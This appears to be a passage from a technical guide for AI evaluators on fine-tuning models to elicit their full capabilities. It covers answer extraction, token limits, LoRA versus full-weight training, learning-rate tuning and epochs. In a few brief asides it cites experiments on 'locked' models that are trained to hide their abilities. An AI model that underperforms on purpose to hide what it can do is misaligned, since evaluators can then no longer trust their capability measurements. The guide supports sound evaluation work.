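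Format and ability can also improve at different times. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a strict score, which counted correct answers only if they had the required tags, and a lenient score, which ignored the tags. A short round of RL raised a small Qwen model's strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% but changed its lenient score much less. Another 2,000 steps raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model did eventually get better at the problems.

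An extractor can also pick out the wrong answer instead of finding none. On one cybersecurity test, the model Primus-Merged gave explanations or repeated the list of options on 950 of 1,072 questions. According to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the extractor took the first letter in the response, often from the repeated list, and the model's score differed from its peers' by 48 points.

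Extraction is often reliable, though. *ABCD* (2026) found that for most models about 98% of outputs followed the requested format. If an extractor finds no answer in 2% of outputs, reading those outputs could raise the score by at most 2 points, though correcting answers that were extracted incorrectly could change it further. The models that evaluators fine-tune may be less reliable than average. *Medmarks* (2026) found that small models and those fine-tuned for medicine were more likely to fail to follow formatting instructions, so its marking program accepts the letter, the text of the option or both. Strong models can also lose points. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a set of linguistics problems, a better parser raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

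Evaluators can guard against these errors by saving every output and scoring both models with a second extractor, which needs no new training. They should also read a sample of the responses marked wrong, from before and after fine-tuning.

### Token limit, temperature and number of attempts

A low token limit can make a capable model look incapable. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and changed only the maximum answer length.

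| Token limit | Answers cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With thinking mode on and a limit of 256, the score was 8.4%, because the reasoning used up the whole allowance. A tight limit can also create a false gain from fine-tuning. If training teaches the model to give shorter answers, more of them will fit, and the score will rise even if the model is no better at the problems. Raising the limit until almost no answers hit it, both before and after training, fixes this. A higher limit won't help if the model stops early on its own. Most of Olmo-3-7B's incomplete reasoning on GSM8K ended before the limit.

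Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Setting it to 0 makes scores steadier but can miss answers that the model finds only some of the time. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong at temperature 0 before RL but answered correctly afterward. They sampled the original model 64 times on each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct.

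| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 100% |

If the model had the same 23.5% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would solve $1 - 0.765^4 = 66\%$ of them within four attempts and 88% within eight. The real figures are lower because some problems were much harder for the model than others.

The number of attempts should match how someone would use the model. Many attempts help a person who can easily check each result, for instance by running a program to see whether it works, but someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one gets only the accuracy of a single attempt. Counting the best of several attempts makes little sense for multiple choice, since four random guesses among four options include the right one 68% of the time.

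These settings can differ between tasks as long as every model gets the same ones. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) lists them for each test. For example, MATH used temperature 0 and up to 1,024 tokens, while a programming test used 20 samples at temperature 0.8 and was scored on the chance that at least one of ten attempts works. The models were trained with a chat template, which most tests also used, but GSM8K used plain text with eight worked examples. Readers can use the list to spot that mismatch and test whether it lowered the score.

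## Adapters or full weights

The evaluator has to decide whether to train all of the model's weights or only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Full-weight training needs a lot of memory, because the training program must store a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for every weight. It usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Training an adapter takes only slightly more hardware than running the model. But if the adapter is too small or badly tuned, the evaluator may mistake its limits for the model's.

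### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is the rank. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and a rank of 16, they contain 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. $A$ usually starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so adding them doesn't change the model's behavior until training begins.

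The rank limits how complicated the change to $W$ can be, and doubling it doubles the number of trained parameters. The scaling factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter affects the output. Some people keep $\alpha$ at 32 for every rank, while others set it to $2r$. At rank 256, the multiplier $\alpha/r$ is 0.125 under the first convention and 2 under the second, so a learning rate that works for one may be far too high or too low for the other.

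The evaluator also chooses which matrices get an adapter. Besides its attention matrices, each layer has MLP matrices, which process each position in the text separately and contain most of the weights. The original LoRA paper adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer, but adapting all the attention and MLP matrices is now common. Evaluators often don't adapt the model's output layer, which can matter when a base model has to learn a chat template.

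LoRA also saves some computation by skipping the gradient for $W$. For an $N \times N$ matrix, the work per token falls from $3N^2$ multiplications to $2N^2 + 6Nr$, or about 67% of the full amount when $N$ is 4096 and $r$ is 16. In practice, this may not save time. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA tended to be slower than full-weight training with standard software and a fixed batch size.

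### When adapters match full-weight training

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two datasets, Tulu 3 for instruction following and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. The researchers compared training all the weights to training adapters of rank 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates for every condition so that a poorly chosen rate would not skew the comparison. For supervised training, they measured log loss instead of task accuracy.

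High-rank adapters and full-weight training had nearly the same learning curves. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The researchers attribute this to an adapter's limited capacity for new information. Once the data exceed that capacity, the loss keeps falling but more slowly. On small and medium datasets, adapters with enough capacity did as well as full-weight training.

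As a very rough guide, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* recommends at least as many adapter parameters as there are tokens in the training answers. An adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 700 million parameters at rank 256, and so about 44 million at rank 16. A thousand demonstrations of 500 tokens contain only 500,000 tokens, so adapter capacity is unlikely to limit a typical elicitation run.

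The guide may overestimate adapter capacity for arbitrary facts. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters on invented names and phone numbers, using datasets of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Accuracy dropped as the number of entries grew, and dropped earlier at lower ranks, although even a small adapter normally has far more than 20,000 parameters. On the more ordinary task of writing clinical notes, Baseten (2025) found that adapters of ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full-weight training at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above did not.

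The choice of layers mattered more than the number of parameters. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million, and adapting both kinds of layer did no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) also found that attention-only adapters performed worst. Not every layer needs an adapter. Qwen3.5-4B has recurrent layers as well as ordinary attention layers, and in *Auto-Features* (2026) it scored 64.49% without adapters on the recurrent layers and 64.54% with them.

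In some settings, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when batches were large. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap grew with the batch size, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so an evaluator can usually avoid the problem.

### The tenfold learning rate

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full-weight training. A fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8, and preliminary results suggested a ratio of about 15 for runs shorter than roughly 100 steps. Thinking Machines Lab warns that people often switch to LoRA, keep their full-weight learning rate and conclude that LoRA works badly.

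*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) shows how large this error can be. A model trained on full weights at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ solved 20.4% of the test problems within 64 attempts, while one trained with a rank-32 adapter at the same rate solved 4.8%. At four times that rate, the models from two adapter runs solved 17.4% and 17.8%, within the range of repeated full-weight runs.

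The ratio of ten depends on how the adapter is set up. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, derived how the best rate should change with rank. With a random $A$ and a fixed $\alpha$, so that the multiplier is proportional to $1/r$, the best rate should hardly change. With a constant multiplier, as when $\alpha = 2r$, it should fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{r}$, so going from rank 2 to rank 512 should lower it by a factor of $\sqrt{256} = 16$. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) used $\alpha = 2r$, and on one mathematics dataset the selected rate fell from $10^{-3}$ to $7 \times 10^{-5}$ over that range, a factor of about 14. Chen and colleagues also found that with $B$ random, $A$ zero and a multiplier of 1, the best LoRA rate was the same as the full-weight rate. Ten times the full-weight rate is therefore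 a sensible centre for a search when $\alpha$ is 32, but the search is still needed.

### Why RL needs so little capacity

In Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning experiments, even rank-1 adapters matched full-weight training. The experiments measured accuracy on mathematics problems from GSM8K, MATH and the harder DeepMath collection.

The researchers had expected this result from an estimate of how much information training supplies. In supervised training, every token of a reference answer carries information. In the kind of RL they used, each answer earns a single score, which supplies roughly one bit if the answer is simply marked right or wrong. Their MATH run had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so training could supply at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number.

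The true amount of information may be much lower, and it is zero if every attempt fails. The argument is also only about capacity. An adapter with room for the solution may still fail to reach it because training is unstable.

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments, reports a similar result for a model with 3 billion weights. Over 500 steps, a rank-1 adapter with ten times the learning rate of full-weight training reached the same average reward during training.

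### Why an earlier study found a gap

The title of Biderman and colleagues' paper seems to contradict these results. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, with adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices and $\alpha = 2r$. Two of their datasets contained questions with answers, and two contained ordinary code or web pages for continued pretraining. The table gives accuracy after four epochs for the question-and-answer datasets and after 20 billion tokens for the continued pretraining datasets. The three ranks correspond to about 40, 160 and 640 million trained parameters.

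| Training data | Test | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Mathematics questions, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 58.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 16.2% | 19.6% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages, 14.7 billion tokens, partly repeated | GSM8K | 15.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 29.3% |

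Data size explains much of the disagreement. The data in the last two rows contain more than twenty tokens for every parameter in the largest adapter, and Thinking Machines Lab agrees that LoRA falls short under such conditions. On the question-and-answer data, rank 256 matched or nearly matched full-weight training. Full-weight training on the programming questions reached 49.7% by the eighth epoch, the same score the adapter had after four.

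The two studies differ more about low ranks. Biderman and colleagues' rank-64 adapter had twice as many parameters as there were tokens in the programming data, so by the rough guide it should have been large enough, yet it scored well below full-weight training. Layer choice can't explain this, because both studies adapted all the layers. Batch size may have contributed, as Biderman and colleagues used batches of 192 for the programming questions and 768 for the mathematics. But Thinking Machines Lab found that the batch penalty didn't depend on rank, whereas in Biderman and colleagues' study a higher rank removed the gap.

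Learning-rate tuning may also have contributed, although both groups searched for good rates. For Python code, Biderman and colleagues settled on the same rate for LoRA and full-weight training. Because they used a larger $\alpha$, their rates are hard to compare directly with Thinking Machines Lab's. The remaining difference is what the groups measured. Log loss averages over every token, while a program passes or fails as a whole, so a small difference in loss may come with a larger one in accuracy.

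When Biderman and colleagues trained on Tülu 2, an earlier version of the instruction data in the 2025 study, LoRA and full-weight training did about equally well on conversation, general knowledge and school mathematics. Even at rank 16, LoRA matched full-weight training in conversation, though it was somewhat weaker at mathematics. Full-weight training performed best after two epochs, while LoRA needed four, so comparing them after the same number of epochs can understate LoRA's performance.

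"Forgets less" refers to abilities outside the training data. After training on Python code, models averaged 54.5% on three tests of language and common sense with full-weight training and 61.7% with a rank-256 adapter. This difference could affect elicitation if the task also needs general abilities that the demonstrations don't cover. However, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes the pattern to testing each method at only one learning rate, and finds that lowering the rate for full-weight training also reduces forgetting.

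### Replications and disagreements in 2026

The largest replication broadly supports parity between LoRA and full-weight training. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four business datasets, using 5,000 examples from each. Full-weight training had an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the margins were small. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the full-weight improvement. Raising LoRA's rank helped up to about 64 and made almost no difference after that.

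O'Neill and colleagues' best LoRA learning rate was about 33 times the full-weight rate, not ten. The figure is approximate because they tried only a few widely spaced rates, and their short runs may favour a higher ratio. They also lowered the rate gradually during training, while Thinking Machines Lab kept it constant. When O'Neill and colleagues tried a constant rate, their usual LoRA rate worked less well.

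Tuning the learning rate equally for both methods also removed a gap in task accuracy. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a small model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 seeds per method. At conventional learning rates, full-weight training scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. After the same search over six rates for each method, the scores were 84.1% and 84.4%. The conventional LoRA rate was too high here, so raising it would have widened the apparent gap.

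Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They trained models on conversations that followed a flowchart, such as booking a trip, then had another model rate how well each one carried out the procedure. On a scale of 1 to 5, full-weight training scored 4.11 and adapters of ranks 16 to 128 scored between 2.10 and 2.54. With a different judge, the gap was smaller but still clear. However, the rank-32 adapter had a lower loss on held-out conversations (0.81, compared with 0.89 for full-weight training), so an evaluator who chose between the two by loss would have picked the worse model.

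They argue that following procedures requires high-rank changes. The best rank-128 approximation to the full-weight change captured only 43–51% of its squared size. This shows that an adapter can't copy the full-weight change, but a different, simpler change might work just as well. Biderman and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation in a similar analysis.

Dennis and colleagues also used only one learning rate for LoRA, with $\alpha = 2r$. According to Chen and colleagues' theory, a fixed rate with that setting is increasingly too high as the rank rises, which could explain why rank 128 had the lowest score for task success. Dennis and colleagues reply that the adapter's loss had already reached its minimum, so another rate wouldn't have helped. But loss was a poor guide to performance in this experiment, so their reply doesn't rule out the explanation. Trying several learning rates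 and scoring each on the task itself could test it.

In RL, the 2026 evidence supports using low ranks but does not support the idea that a larger adapter is always safer. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on hard mathematics problems with the same protocol at every rank.

| Rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

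Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such collapse. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to a combination of batch size, number of updates, learning-rate schedule and other training details. Larger batches didn't prevent the collapse. An evaluator who had tried only rank 128 would have reported under 5% for a model that can reach at least 79%.

### Choosing an adapter and checking that it is large enough

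For a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, an adapter on all layers is usually enough, provided the evaluator tunes its learning rate separately. Rank 32 or 64 is a reasonable start for SFT. For RL, a rank between 1 and 32 should have enough capacity, and the results above are a reason to check that training remains stable before going much higher.

Running both methods makes sense if the training data have more tokens than the adapter has parameters, if the task involves long procedures, or if the score is close to a threshold that would change a decision. Each method needs its own search, and the evaluator should pick the result with the better task score on the validation set. Full-weight training isn't always stronger, and it recovered less than LoRA did on Niyigaba and colleagues' locked models. If full-weight training is too expensive, comparing the methods on a smaller model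 from the same family can reveal a faulty adapter set-up, although it can't prove that the larger model would show the same gap.

QLoRA saves more memory by quantising the frozen weights (storing them with fewer bits) and training an ordinary adapter on top. The evidence on whether this lowers scores is mixed. Biderman and colleagues cite one study in which QLoRA matched full-weight training on MMLU for models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and another in which it did worse on a mixture of tests that included mathematics and programming. They trained their own unquantised adapters on the same Tülu 2 data as the second study, and these did about as well as full-weight training. Quantisation may therefore have caused the shortfall, but the tuning may also have differed. If an evaluator has too little memory to avoid quantising, one unquantised run on a smaller model is a useful check.

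Comparing the training curve with that of full-weight training helps show whether a low score comes from too small an adapter or a bad learning rate. With a fixed $\alpha$, adapters of different ranks learn at almost the same speed in the first steps, so an early gap points to the learning rate or the choice of layers. An adapter that lacks capacity keeps up with full-weight training at first and falls behind later.

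| What the evaluator sees | Likely cause | Next run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls slowly from the start at every rank | Learning rate too low, or attention-only adapter | Raise the rate; adapt the MLP matrices |
| Loss matches a higher rank at first, then falls behind | Rank too low for the data | Quadruple the rank and search for the rate again |
| More data help full-weight training but not the adapter | Rank too low for the data | The same, or train all the weights |
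| A low rank works and a high rank collapses | Unstable training | Keep the low rank, or lower the rate |
| Loss is as good as with full weights, but the task score is lower | Loss is a poor guide to this task | Choose the rate and checkpoint by task score |

The Python results in Biderman and colleagues' study show how an adapter can run short of capacity. Between 4 and 20 billion tokens, full-weight training improved from 21.8% to 26.3%, while the rank-16 adapter rose only from 15.4% to 16.2%. At rank 256, the adapter needed all 20 billion tokens to reach 22.4%, about what full-weight training had achieved with 4 billion. An evaluator who looked only at the rank-16 curve might have mistaken its plateau for the model's limit.

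## Learning rate, batch size and number of epochs

The wrong learning rate can make a score misleading even when the adapter is large enough. The right rate depends partly on the number of training steps. A run with 400 examples, batches of 16 and five epochs has only 125 steps. A rate that works well over several thousand steps may leave the model almost unchanged after so few.

### Why a rate can be too low or too high

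Take a single weight $w$ whose best value is zero, and suppose that the loss near that value is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$. The number $\lambda$ is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value. The gradient is $\lambda w$, so one training step gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\lambda w = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w.$$

If $\eta = 1/\lambda$, the weight reaches its best value in one step. If $\eta = 0.01/\lambda$, each step removes 1% of the remaining distance, so about 61% of the original distance is left after 50 steps. If $\eta = 2.5/\lambda$, each step overshoots and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side. After ten steps, the weight is 58 times as far from its best value as it was at the start. Any rate above $2/\lambda$ makes the weight diverge.

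A model has many weights, and the curvature differs from one direction to another. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. This direction limits the rate, because a step that is too large there makes training diverge even if it is far too small in every other direction. The best rate therefore follows the rule

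$$\eta^* \propto \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tested this rule on versions of LoRA that start from different adapter values. One of them, PiSSA, takes its starting values from the largest components of the original matrix instead of from random numbers and zeros. Its initial curvature was about ten times that of ordinary LoRA, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. Two other versions had up to 100 times the curvature, but their best learning rates were only about 18 times lower. The rule predicts the direction better than the size. One reason may be that the curvature changes during training. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradient for each weight, which the simple calculation does not include.

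Estimating the curvature for one layer took about ten minutes on a single GPU. The estimate can help an evaluator decide where to start searching with an unfamiliar method, but it doesn't replace the search.

### Warm-up and decay

Training programs usually vary the learning rate during a run. During warm-up, it rises from near zero to its peak over the first few per cent of the steps. Warm-up helps because Adam rescales steps using averages of past gradients, and there are few of these at the start, so full-sized steps could be badly scaled. After the peak, the rate gradually falls, which lets the weights settle near a good solution. At a constant rate they would keep moving around it, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient.

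A common schedule is cosine decay,

$$\eta(s) = \frac{\eta_{\text{peak}}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi s}{S}\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of steps after warm-up and $s$ is the number completed so far. Lee and colleagues warmed up over 3% of the steps and then used cosine decay. Chen and colleagues warmed up over 5% and let the rate fall to a tenth of its peak. Neither group compared schedules, so their results don't show how much the choice matters.

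A reported learning rate means different things under different schedules. Under cosine decay to zero, the average rate is half the peak, so a constant rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ trains the model much more than a peak of the same value. Warm-up also needs care in short runs, because 3% of 125 steps is fewer than four steps.

### One model at twelve learning rates

Lee and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with nine published variants. They tried learning rates spanning roughly three orders of magnitude, each about 1.8 times the one before. The tasks were mathematics, programming, common-sense reasoning and instruction following. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. The researchers trained the two smaller models three times at each setting and averaged the scores.

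When each method used a well-chosen learning rate, the variants had almost no advantage. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of the ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another. In the main comparisons on the other three models, a smaller set of five methods differed by at most 1.81 points.

The results for Gemma-3-1B show how much the learning rate matters. Lee and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions, using an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 128. The table gives the model's average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH.

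| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 9.78% | 6.88% | 5.70% |
| $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 11.16% | 9.12% | 6.95% |
| $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 13.58% | 10.79% | 9.41% |
| $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 15.48% | 13.23% | 11.43% |
| $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 18.43% | 15.65% | 13.68% |
| $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | **20.00%** | 17.54% | 15.92% |
| $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 19.93% | 19.73% | 18.58% |
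| $6.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 17.99% | **20.46%** | 19.60% |
| $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | 11.71% | 19.83% | **20.32%** |
| $2.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1.52% | 13.33% | 16.95% |
| $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1.27% | 1.48% | 0.09% |
| $6.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Suppose three evaluators use the same model, data and adapter with a batch size of 16, and each tries only one learning rate. The first uses a rate of $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, gets 9.78% and concludes that the model can solve about one problem in ten. The second uses $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and gets 20.00%, or one in five. The third uses $2 \times 10^{-3}$, gets 1.52% and concludes that the model can hardly do mathematics.

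A learning rate that is too low is harder to notice than one that is too high, because the resulting errors can be mistaken for a lack of ability. Lee and colleagues show a model's answers to a question about how many ways there are to choose three boys out of eight and two girls out of six. The correct answer is 840. After training at the lowest rate, the model set out to choose three boys and two girls but then calculated 16, as a model that is weak at mathematics might. After training at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, it answered correctly. After training at $2 \times 10^{-3}$, it kept repeating the same few words, so anyone who read the output would see that something was wrong.

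A poor learning rate can also reverse a comparison. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, PiSSA scored 16.10% and ordinary LoRA 11.16%, a lead of about 5 points for PiSSA. At $6.3 \times 10^{-4}$, ordinary LoRA led by almost 5 points. Their best scores, 20.61% and 20.00%, differed by only 0.61 points. Comparing two models at a single learning rate could be misleading in the same way.

Many published comparisons are open to this error. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers that proposed improvements to LoRA, 54 of them from major conferences and journals. Fewer than 30% tried at least three learning rates for the ordinary LoRA baseline, and 46 used one fixed rate. Only one paper tuned the learning rate and batch size and compared ranks. These papers are about training methods, so the figures don't show how often safety evaluators tune the learning rate.

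*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks. LoRA and its variants were much more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

Some tasks are less sensitive to the learning rate. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to follow instructions, its score stayed between 26.6% and 28.2% at learning rates from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6.3 \times 10^{-4}$, a more than 300-fold range, then fell to 15.3% at $2 \times 10^{-3}$. A single guess would probably have been good enough there, but an evaluator can't know that before trying several rates.

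### Changing the batch size

A larger batch averages the gradient over more examples, which makes the gradient less noisy and allows larger steps. It also means fewer steps for a fixed number of epochs, so each step has to move the weights further. In the Gemma table, the best rate rises from $2 \times 10^{-4}$ at a batch size of 16 to $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ at 128, a factor of about 5.5 for a batch 8 times larger. Scaling the rate in proportion to the batch size therefore gives a good first guess, though slightly high here.

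If the evaluator tunes the learning rate, the batch size hardly matters over this range, since the best scores at the three batch sizes are 20.00%, 20.46% and 20.32%. But changing only one of the two can lower the score. For example, an evaluator who gets a bigger GPU and raises the batch size from 16 to 128 but keeps the learning rate at $2 \times 10^{-4}$ would see the score fall from 20.00% to 15.92%.

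Very large batches do worse even with a tuned learning rate. The best score Lee and colleagues could reach began to fall at a batch size of 256. This may be because larger batches mean fewer training steps per epoch. With 100,000 examples, an epoch has 6,250 steps at a batch size of 16 but fewer than 200 at 512. With 400 examples, a batch size of 128 gives only four steps, the last with only 16 examples. A batch size of 8 or 16 is a more sensible starting point for a typical elicitation run.

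### Reusing a rate for another rank or for full-weight training

A learning-rate search takes a lot of compute, so it helps to know when its result carries over to other settings. Lee and colleagues' results provide an independent check on Chen and colleagues' rule for LoRA ranks. Lee and colleagues kept the multiplier $\alpha/r$ at 1, and in that case the rule predicts that the best learning rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{r}$. Between ranks 4 and 256, the predicted fall is a factor of $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and the measured fall was a factor of 5.6. The two agree closely, given that neighbouring rates on the search grid differed by a factor of 1.8.

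The amount of data has a smaller effect on the best learning rate. When Lee and colleagues increased the training set from 5,000 to 395,000 examples, the best rate fell by a factor of only 3.1. An evaluator can therefore search first on part of the data and then test a few nearby rates on the full set.

A learning rate can also carry over from adapters to full-weight training if the adapters start with $B$ random, $A$ zero and a multiplier of 1. Chen and colleagues show theoretically that the best rate then depends on the model's width in the same way for both methods, which is necessary for the rates to match but doesn't guarantee it. They tested rates spaced by factors of two on language, vision and image-generation models, and the best rates for the two methods were close in most cases. One exception was RoBERTa-large, an older text classifier, which needed a slightly lower rate for full-weight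 training.

An evaluator could save a lot of hardware by searching for the learning rate with adapters on cheaper GPUs, then trying that rate and its neighbours on the full weights. In Chen and colleagues' RL experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, full-weight training took more than twice as much GPU memory as a rank-256 adapter. The usual LoRA software starts with $A$ random and $B$ zero, and the evaluator has to change this initialization before the search. Otherwise, the adapter rate will probably be too high for the full weights, often by a factor of about ten.

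Chen and colleagues found that, with the usual starting values and a multiplier of 1, doubling the best rate could make training much worse or cause it to diverge. Gemma's scores fell more gently, but in both studies a rate several times too high was worse than one several times too low. An evaluator who can do only one run should therefore choose a rate slightly below the one they expect to be best.

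The learning rate needs more precise tuning in RL than in SFT. A low rate mostly slows SFT down, but in Chen and colleagues' RL experiment, rates that were too low or too high substantially reduced the final reward and made runs take two to four times as long. For RL, testing learning rates spaced by factors of two is safer than spacing them by factors of three.

### How many epochs

Evaluators often have only a few hundred examples, so one epoch gives very few training steps. Repeating the examples for more epochs adds steps. In the experiments on locked models, Greenblatt and colleagues trained on a single demonstration hundreds of times, and Taylor and colleagues used 64 epochs.

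In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) tested repetition directly. They trained base models on long worked solutions for a fixed 51,200 steps with a batch size of 1. Some runs used 51,200 different examples once each, while others repeated a few hundred many times. The table gives the average accuracy on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The last column gives the share of training tokens for which Olmo3-7B's top prediction was correct.

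| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens predicted (Olmo3-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% | 100% |
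| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after 128 epochs on 400 examples as after one epoch on 51,200. Its accuracy stopped rising at about the time it had memorised the training set. Qwen3-4B memorised sooner, peaked at 8 epochs and then fell to less than half its best score. They had tuned the learning rate only for the one-epoch runs, so a lower rate might have delayed this decline. They also used a single seed.

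An evaluator with a fixed set of examples can sometimes raise the score by training for more epochs. In a second experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions written by Qwen3-8B. With 1,600 solutions, going from 4 epochs to 16 raised the average score from 22.1% to 35.5%. Solutions from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B never got the average above 22% in the reported runs, so repetition doesn't make up for weak demonstrations.

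Much of the gain came from the model finishing its answers more often. On GPQA, Olmo3-7B finished its answer in 31% of attempts after one epoch, 62% after four and 99% after sixteen. Of the finished answers, 43%, 46% and 41% were correct. The main GPQA results are several points lower than this breakdown implies, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The questions the model finished early in training may also have been easier, in which case similar accuracy on a harder mix of questions later would mean it did get better at answering. Even so, training seems to have taught the model mainly to stop reasoning and give an answer. This supports Kopiczko and colleagues' suggestion that repetition may bring out existing abilities more than it adds new ones. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones.

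### Memorising answers and learning the task

Kopiczko and colleagues recommend adding epochs until the model predicts nearly every training token. This rule may fail if the targets are single letters. The answers to 300 questions with four options contain at most 600 bits of information, and even a small adapter can store far more. The model can therefore memorize the letter for each question without getting better at the subject. After that, the training loss and its gradient are close to zero, so further epochs teach it very little.

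Worked solutions are harder to memorise than answers alone, and many of their steps recur in other problems, so learning to predict them is more likely to help on new questions. Validation accuracy distinguishes this kind of learning from memorisation. If training accuracy rises from 60% to 100% while validation accuracy stays at 52%, the model has memorised the answers.

Validation loss is less reliable for this purpose because it depends on the probability the model gives to one reference solution, whereas accuracy usually depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model initially gives a 50% probability to the reference solution, 20% to another correct solution and 30% to wrong ones. After more training, the probabilities are 10%, 75% and 15%. The loss on the reference solution has risen from 1 bit to 3.3 bits, but the chance of a correct answer has also risen, from 70% to 85%.

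The same thing can happen with one-letter answers if the model becomes overconfident. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions before and after extra epochs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 65 |
| Probability of the correct letter when right | 60% | 99% |
| Probability of the correct letter when wrong | 30% | 1% |
| Average loss | 1.1 bits | 2.3 bits |

The loss has doubled because each of the 35 remaining mistakes now costs 6.6 bits, although the model makes fewer of them.

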